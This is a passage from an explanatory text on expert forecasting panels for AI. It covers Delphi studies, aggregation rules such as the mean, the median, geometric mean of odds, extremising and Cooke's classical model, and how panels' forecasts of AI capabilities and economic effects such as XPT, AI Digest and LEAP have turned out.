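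The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The organisers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of answers were exactly at the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. By this rule, the panel agreed on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Some of that difference comes from the rule. If the median is 5, at least half the panel must have answered 5, which is already close to the 60% threshold. A median of 3 doesn't require half the panel to have answered 3, because answers can fall on either side of it.

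The paper's main text reports the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, so it doesn't show what the second and third rounds added. The organisers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This saved time and probably helped to keep 79% of the panel to the end, but it also made it easiest to leave answers unchanged. The data are public, so other researchers can check how many experts revised any of their answers.

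### When the aim is to find disagreement

A policy Delphi is a version of the method for questions with no single correct answer, and is meant to map opinions instead of merging them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used one in mid-2024 to study the future of AI regulation in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 policymakers, academics and specialists from think tanks and industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second.

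The experts rated separately how desirable and how likely several developments were, such as new citizen panels on AI in the European Union. They tended to think the policies they most wanted were less likely to happen. They also largely agreed that enforcement would matter more than technical details in keeping regulation up to date.

These experts hoped for one thing and expected another, which is mildly reassuring because people often suspect forecasters of wishful thinking. By contrast, Gordon and Helmer's automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment caused by automation, and generally thought the most desirable ones were also the most likely. That could have been wishful thinking, or a fair judgement that governments would adopt popular and effective measures.

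However, the European study didn't give its members a real chance to revise their answers. Only 12 people took part in both rounds. The second questionnaire contained new questions and mentioned the first round's results only in general terms, partly because newcomers had no earlier answers to revise. This suited the aim of collecting many views, but it made the study closer to two linked surveys than to a classical Delphi study. There is no way to tell from it whether the experts would have changed their minds after reading each other's arguments.

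Most Delphi studies of AI have each covered a single sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. Ojanen and colleagues found very few, if any, on how to govern AI.

### Why nobody went back to the OECD's survey

In the OECD's modified Delphi method, the computer scientists rated the test questions privately, then saw the results and discussed them in a three-hour online meeting. Afterwards, the organisers invited them to change any ratings they no longer agreed with.

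During the meeting, experts often said how they would change their ratings, but none of them went back and changed them. The organisers dropped the option from later studies. Baret and colleagues suggest that the experts felt they had already given their revised judgement in the discussion. The survey was also long, and repeating it would have taken more time than the organisers thought they could ask for.

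The organisers had to supplement the ratings with their own account of what people had said. On the 2021 numeracy questions, for example, the ratings were split, but the experts' comments and discussion showed broad agreement. The meeting may have cleared up misunderstandings about the task, or those who still disagreed may have stopped saying so. A second set of private ratings would have helped show which had happened. The project later shifted its emphasis to direct measures of AI's performance, such as benchmark results, which the experts had already been citing.

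A mixed panel that has only an afternoon should therefore collect the second answers before anyone leaves the meeting. It also has to choose which questions to discuss. The OECD's original pilot study had 113 questions, and a three-hour meeting would allow about a minute and a half for each. If the organiser gathers ratings and short written reasons beforehand and selects ten questions, the group can spend 15 minutes on each and still have half an hour left. Members can privately rate each question again right after discussing it.

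Most of the ten questions should be ones where the first ratings differ widely, since some panelists may have misunderstood the wording or lack a fact that a colleague knows. But one or two should be ones where nearly everyone agrees, in case the whole panel shares a mistake. For those, the facilitator can ask each person what evidence they used, to check whether they all relied on the same paper.

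Some disagreement will remain, as it did after long debates in the XPT, and the panel should publish it along with both sets of ratings. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, disagreement about who is exposed to a risk was mostly about facts, so better data could reduce it, but disagreement about who should be responsible was mostly about values, and more rounds or data may never settle it.

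## Combining the answers into one estimate

When a panel still disagrees, publishing every rating gives the fullest report, but most readers want one figure, so the organisers have to choose a rule for combining the ratings. Suppose five panelists estimate the probability that by 2030 an AI system will run a profitable company without human help. They say 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Rule | How to apply it | Result |
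|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 21.4% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers, then take the mean of the rest | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert each answer to odds, multiply them, take the fifth root and convert back | 13.1% |
| Median | Put the answers in order and take the middle one | 10% |

The geometric mean is calculated from odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so 60% becomes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 2% becomes about 0.02. The product of the five odds is about 0.0000767 and its fifth root is 0.150, which converts back to a probability of 0.150/1.150 = 13.1%.

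The mean is more than twice the median, so an organiser can double the headline figure without anyone on the panel changing their mind.

### What the simple rules assume

The mean is the right choice if one panelist is correct and nobody can tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2%.

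Using means also keeps the probabilities of a set of outcomes adding up to 100%. In Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, the mean probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress add up to exactly 100%, but the medians add up to 98.3%. Murphy and colleagues usually report medians for LEAP, but they switched to means on the scenario questions for this reason.

However, the highest answers dominate the mean when an event is unlikely. The 60% answer contributes 12 of the mean's 21.4 percentage points. If the panelist who said 2% had said 1 in 100,000, the mean would fall only to 21.0%, even though such a low figure implies very strong evidence.

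With the geometric mean of odds, the same change would lower the result from 13.1% to 3.2%. That drop is reasonable if the panelist knows something the others don't, but bad if they were careless with zeros. An answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0% whatever the others say, so organisers who use this rule usually have to set a minimum answer. Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge, and one puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50% while the other puts it at one in a trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is one in a million, but the first engineer's estimate is reason enough to keep everyone off the bridge.

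The best argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it responds correctly to new evidence. If a news report doubles every panelist's odds, the geometric mean also doubles, and the estimate rises to 23.1%. The mean of the probabilities rises to 30.6%, but the corresponding odds increase by only about 60%.

The median protects a panel's estimate against typing errors, misread questions and deliberate exaggeration. But it stays at 10% whether the two highest answers are 30% and 60% or 95% and 99%. It can also jump when the middle answers are far apart. A sixth panelist who said 40% would double it to 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%. A trimmed mean is a compromise that works better in large panels, because dropping the highest and lowest of five answers discards 40% of them.

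The choice of rule often matters less in practice than in this example. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.138 for the mean of the forecasts, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of the odds. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered these scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116, a bigger improvement than switching between rules. The rules differ most when some answers are close to 0% or 100%, which is common on questions about AI catastrophes.

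### Extremising

All these rules produce a figure between the lowest and highest answers, but sometimes the panel as a whole has reason to be more confident than any of its members. Suppose two people forecast whether an AI company will release its next model on time, and each has followed two earlier releases, both on time. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so each person says 3/4. If they followed four different releases, they have seen four successes in four attempts between them, and the panel should say 5/6, or 83%.

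Neither person made a mistake, yet their average of 75% is too cautious. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* reports that averages tend to be too high for unlikely events and too low for near-certain ones, even if every forecaster is well calibrated. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extend the argument to quantities. If growth is normally 2% and several economists forecast 3% for different reasons, the combined forecast should be above 3%.

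Extremising corrects for this caution by raising the combined odds to a power above 1. With a power of 1.5, the five panelists' odds of 0.150 become 0.150^1.5 = 0.058, and the estimate falls from 13.1% to 5.5%. The equivalent formula for a probability p and a power a is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the correction helps. People who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly keep their answers nearer to 50%, and averaging preserves that caution even when the group together has most of the evidence. Random errors also pull the mean towards 50%, because if the best available estimate is 99%, for example, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low. Using the median largely avoids this second problem.

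They tested the idea on the first year of the IARPA tournament, in which 1,973 people forecast international events. For each of 80 yes-or-no questions, they split the forecasters by self-rated knowledge into a more expert half and a less expert half. They then searched for the power that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasts combined | Best power | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
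| Mean of the more expert half | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Median of the more expert half | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Mean of the less expert half | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Median of the less expert half | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert half needed more extremising, which fits the explanation, since people who know they are missing more information should forecast more cautiously. After the correction, their combined forecast was slightly better than that of the self-rated experts. The gains are somewhat overstated because Baron and colleagues chose each power after seeing the results, although leaving out any one question barely changed the power. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also found that extremising the geometric mean of odds worked best on tournament data from more than 1,300 experts. Even without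 extremising, the geometric mean beat the ordinary mean and the median.

Those powers would drastically change an AI panel's estimate. A power of 2.43 would cut the five panelists' mean from 21.4% to 4.1%. Whether that improves the estimate depends on how much of their evidence the panelists share.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) works through the problem with examples like the one about model releases. If the two people followed one release in common, they have seen only three between them, and their combined forecast should be 4/5, or 80%, instead of 83%. If both releases were the same, it should stay at 75%. Shared evidence can even require a forecast closer to 50% than the average is. Suppose the shared release was on time, as was the first person's other release, but the second person's other release was late. Their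 forecasts are 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. Together they have seen two on-time releases out of three, so the right answer is 60%.

Members of an AI panel often rely on the same METR charts, company announcements and starting values, so they probably resemble the pair who followed the same releases more than the pair who didn't. The Metaculus results are another reason for caution. Forecasters there can see what others have predicted, and a power of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score (0.115 instead of 0.116) and gave a worse result on a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Baron and colleagues have also found cases where the best power was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme.

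Lichtendahl and colleagues also object to pushing every forecast away from 50%. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% one, even though it is nearer to 50%. The correction should push a forecast away from the base rate, the figure everyone would give without special evidence.

This can reverse the direction of the adjustment. If the base rate for the five panelists' question is 5%, their combined 13.1% means that their evidence on balance favours the event. Raising the odds relative to that base rate to the power of 1.5 increases the estimate to about 20%, whereas the usual method lowers it to 5.5%. Lichtendahl and colleagues built the base rate into a new method, which combined forecasts of loan defaults and faulty used cars more accurately than existing methods did. The new method also differed in other ways, so the base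 rate may not explain the whole gain. They were also combining the outputs of algorithms, and could calculate the base rate from thousands of past cases. On most questions about advanced AI, the panelists would disagree about the base rate as well.

### Cooke's classical model

The rules so far treat all panelists alike. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such one-size-fits-all methods with customised ones, which need data on past performance. Few AI experts have a forecasting record, so organisers who want to give better forecasters more weight usually have to test the panelists to get that data.

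The best-known procedure is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. It has five steps.

1. The organisers write test questions, preferably 10 or more, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the experts don't.
2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question and every real one. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
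3. The organisers count how often the truth fell in each band and calculate a calibration score. This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
4. They calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

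For step 3, let s be the share of true answers that fell in a band and p the share that should have fallen there. The mismatch D is the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bands. With N test questions, 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the organisers read the probability from this standard curve.

For step 4, let r be the fraction of the whole plausible range that a band covers. The information score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the bands, averaged over the questions. Suppose a question asks for a percentage and any value from 0 to 100 is plausible. An expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles scores 0, because those answers add no information to the plausible range. An expert who gives 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16.

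Here are three invented experts after 20 test questions. The second column gives percentiles of typical width for each.

| Expert | Typical percentiles | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10, 30, 50 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 45% |
| Emil | 20, 30, 40 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 55% |
| Farah | 28, 30, 32 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.59 | 0% |

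Dana is perfectly calibrated, but Emil gets more weight because his ranges are half as wide and only a little less reliable. Half the true answers fell outside Farah's 90% ranges, so she gets no weight with any ordinary cut-off and would get a negligible amount without one. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

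To find out whether these weights help, researchers have to test them on questions that weren't used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 professional studies. They used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,000 tries if the two methods were equally good.

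That result is less decisive than it looks, because the comparison scored forecasts by the product of calibration and information, which the method also uses to choose the weights. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about 75% as high. A planner who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges from equal weights.

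In an earlier check, the decision scientist Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the forecast on the missing question. Cooke objected that this is unfair to performance weights, because the experts who did badly on the missing question gain weight and so have more influence on the forecast for it. The objection is sound, but Clemen's broader worry about fitting weights to a handful of questions still applies. Lichtendahl and colleagues also quote a 1993 study by Winkler and Poses of doctors' forecasts of survival in intensive care, which concluded that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more elaborate methods.

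An easier alternative is to weight people by their own ratings of their expertise. Baron and colleagues report that this improved the combined forecast in the IARPA tournament, with zero weight for the lowest ratings. But those forecasters rated themselves separately on each question, and professors whose reputations are at stake may be less candid.

### Test questions for an AI panel

A good test question for an AI panel resembles the real ones, has a numerical answer, and will have a known result within weeks. For example, the organisers could ask:

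- how long a software task a newly released model will complete half the time, before METR publishes its measurement;
- what score the best model will have on a named benchmark at the end of next month;
- what share of firms will report using AI in the next official business survey;
- how much a named technology company will report spending on data centres next quarter;
- what the next official estimate of annual productivity growth will be.

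Questions about facts already on record are faster to score but easier to look up, especially now that panelists can ask an AI model.

The questions also have to cover different parts of the subject. If 15 of 20 are about benchmarks, one unexpectedly strong model could make almost the whole panel look badly calibrated. The calibration formula treats the 20 results as independent, so it would overstate the evidence they provide. Questions about benchmarks also favour people who follow model releases closely, and these people may have no special insight into wages. A mixed panel could therefore calculate one set of weights for questions about capability and another for questions about economic effects, though each set would need its own ten or more test questions.

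Weights based on such short-term questions are easiest to defend for forecasts of the next year or two, while equal weights are probably safer for forecasts of 2045.

### When one number hides two camps

The five panelists' mean is 21.4%, the same as if they had all said 21.4%, but none of them would accept that figure as their own view. A single figure hides similar disagreement on many LEAP questions. When LEAP asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the median forecast was 60%. But a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less, so a company that planned for 60% would have been following a forecast that many of the experts rejected.

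For quantities, organisers can measure how much of the spread comes from disagreement. The calculation uses the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first term on the right is the experts' own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. Suppose two economists forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. One expects 10%, the other expects 30%, and each gives a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of their own variances is 25 and the variance of their means is 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total variance of 125. If both had expected 20% with a standard deviation of about 11 points, the mean and total variance would have been the same, but none of the variance would have come from disagreement. The economists should compare their reasons in the first case, but in the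 second they may have to wait to learn more.

Murphy and colleagues did this for every LEAP question on which experts gave a range. They fitted a curve to each expert's percentiles and averaged the curves into one pooled distribution. Across all these questions, the split was 51% disagreement and 49% uncertainty.

The share of variance due to disagreement between experts varied by question. It was 59% for forecasts of how much revenue from new drugs would come from AI-discovered ones in 2027, and 47% for self-driving taxi trips in 2030. For assisted work hours, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution grew from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030. The share due to disagreement rose from 35% to 47%, so the experts' forecasts moved apart faster than each expert's own range widened.

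These percentages depend on people reporting their uncertainty accurately. If overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, the calculation understates their uncertainty and overstates how much disagreement contributes to the variance. Among members of the public, uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variance. They may disagree more than experts do, or they may be worse at saying how unsure they are.

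A pooled distribution shows disagreement well but may not be the most accurate forecast. Karger and colleagues therefore based their main results on the median of each percentile taken separately, and used pooled distributions only to study disagreement. For the economists' forecasts of economic growth in the late 2020s after rapid AI progress, the 10th percentile was 1.2% by either method, but the 90th was 5.5% using medians and 6.4% in the pooled distribution. The pooled figure is higher because pooling keeps the optimists' forecasts, which hardly affect a median.

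### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues went further in their survey by separating disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had answers from 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the economists, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology more broadly, and two were in a category for the most prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates.

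Everyone forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then for each of the three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The overall forecasts stayed close to recent trends, although the economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth was above most official projections. The forecasts changed considerably in the rapid-progress scenario. There, the median economist expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of that fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, due to AI. The wealthiest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023. The United States has seen comparable figures before. No group's median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that is possible in some economic models of advanced AI.

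The respondents also gave their views on six policies. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers. A guaranteed government job had the support of 14% of economists but 57% of the public. No averaging rule can make these answers more accurate, since people who agree on every forecast may still want different things.

To analyse the disagreement, Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts. They had asked for percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one case and inferred its distribution from those two.

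| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour-force participation, 2030 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
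| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in every column comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where the economists disagree with each other, it is almost entirely about what AI will do to the economy. This contradicts a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, which concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

The survey's other figures help explain why the last row is so small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to the growth they expect by 2030, so moving from 6.7% to 20% raises an economist's overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario differ far more, with a quarter at 2.9% or below and another quarter at 4.5% or above.

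Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI, since the middle half of the economists' probabilities for slow progress ranged from 17% to 60%. This matters little for growth in 2030, because their median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem: people may have imagined different things under the same label. One economist might take "rapid" to mean AI that barely meets the description, while another might imagine something far more capable. The method would count the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is limited, because the written explanations mostly described similar kinds of AI.

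That defence is stronger for 2030 than for 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in the 20 years after that. Two economists could agree on the state of AI in 2030 and on how any given system would affect employment, but expect very different systems by 2050. Disagreement of this kind about AI would appear in the second row of the table, and may be part of the 39.7% for labour-force participation in 2050.

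## How panels' forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody will know for decades which economists were right about 2050, but many forecasts with shorter deadlines have come due since 2022. Some long-range forecasts have also failed already because AI reached the predicted level years early.

### Four months of debate in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked through 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and related subjects. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the next few years well also hold distinctive views about the rest of the century. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they said that teams would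 write explanations meant to change other people's views in the right direction.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, later worked in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' forecasts and reasons. They could earn money by persuading people.

Few of the experts and superforecasters changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

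Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory requires. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate suggests some bias. The difference between the short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

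The format may have made persuasion harder too. Participants who commented on the results recalled teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, as well as hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for feedback. One had wanted to set up calls. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so some teams probably had too few people to argue the experts' side.

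The participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range questions. If both groups expect the same events up to 2030, we can't use those events to tell which group is right about 2100.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers compare these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had given low probabilities to the actual outcomes on the AI questions.

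| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
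| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. We could multiply these ratios, and conclude that the evidence favoured the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, only if the outcomes were unrelated. They were closely related, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all four, so together they count as more than one independent test but far less than four.

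Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts had expected more from technology in general, so they were closer on AI but further off on climate technology, which helps to explain why they lost their advantage overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

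Combining forecasts improved accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, which would put it around the 84th percentile. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favoured these rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result matches what Tetlock found among political experts in the 1980s and 1990s.

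The organisers had hoped to use the short-range results to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no connection between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. So nobody can dismiss either the worried or the unworried by pointing to their record. But the result doesn't show that the two camps are equally reliable about AI, since only some of the 38 questions concerned AI and the camps had largely agreed on the near term.

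The next large batch of questions has deadlines in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

The XPT's participants made their AI forecasts before ChatGPT existed, which helps explain their errors. At the turn of 2025, well after ChatGPT's release, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom it recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

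| | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
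| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. The forecasts for SWE-Bench were too high. Some respondents reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of a test's curve, but this time the rise stopped sooner.

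AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The company raised three of them and removed the fourth, persuasion, from its framework. The median respondent had put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training much help with such weapons. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

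The biggest miss was on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and result. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

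These respondents were more optimistic about AI's progress than almost any other group, but they still expected only half the actual revenue. They overestimated how much the public would notice, expecting concern about technology to grow more than fourfold when it grew by about 40%.

As in the XPT, beliefs about the long run did not predict accuracy. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could be due to chance.

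### LEAP's forecasts and the events of 2026

When LEAP's experts made their first forecasts in the summer of 2025, they saw that the best model had solved 19% of FrontierMath's problems. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, the best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most.

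LEAP's rules call for a test on the April 2025 version of the benchmark, but the September score probably refers to a later, corrected version. In June 2026 the developer corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If more than a quarter of the old answer key was wrong, even a perfect mathematician would score below 75% on it. LEAP could then officially record that its experts expected too much, but that would not be evidence about AI's ability.

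Late in 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

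A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 then solved five. Going from one to five looks like a bigger step than going from three to five, and luck matters a lot with so few problems. The question also resolves to the best score any model achieves, so one lucky run can set the result. Even so, the median expert had in effect expected the best model to solve two problems in 2026 and five in 2030.

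In spring 2026, LEAP asked about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time. AI had nearly reached the median forecasts for the end of the year before the survey closed. The median expert expected the length to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert gave only a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2030. That implies a doubling time of more than three years after 2026. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

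LEAP has done better on some other questions. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

### Thirty years early on mathematics

The largest error concerns open problems in mathematics. In ESPAI's December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven prize problems, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November, as AIhub reported, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

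One early result doesn't refute a median forecast, because a forecaster whose median is 2054 still gives some chance to 2026. For example, if they thought every year equally likely to bring the first success, a median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by November 2026. A careful forecaster could be that unlucky once. But the forecast is harder to excuse given that AI solved one of the seven prize problems and helped prove another in the same autumn, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

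LEAP's panelists did slightly better than ESPAI's. They estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 20.4% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5% for 2030.

Those forecasts may score well anyway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. That means LEAP can't settle its question as "yes" before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no". Mayland noticed this and gave 2027 a probability of 2%.

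Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". Judged on whether AI would solve such a problem, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. Under LEAP's rules, however, the answer for 2027 will be "no", which gives the forecast a nearly perfect score of 0.005. LEAP's answer for 2030 could also be "no". The institute announced the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after it was published, and 2030 would be too early if there is a similar delay this time.

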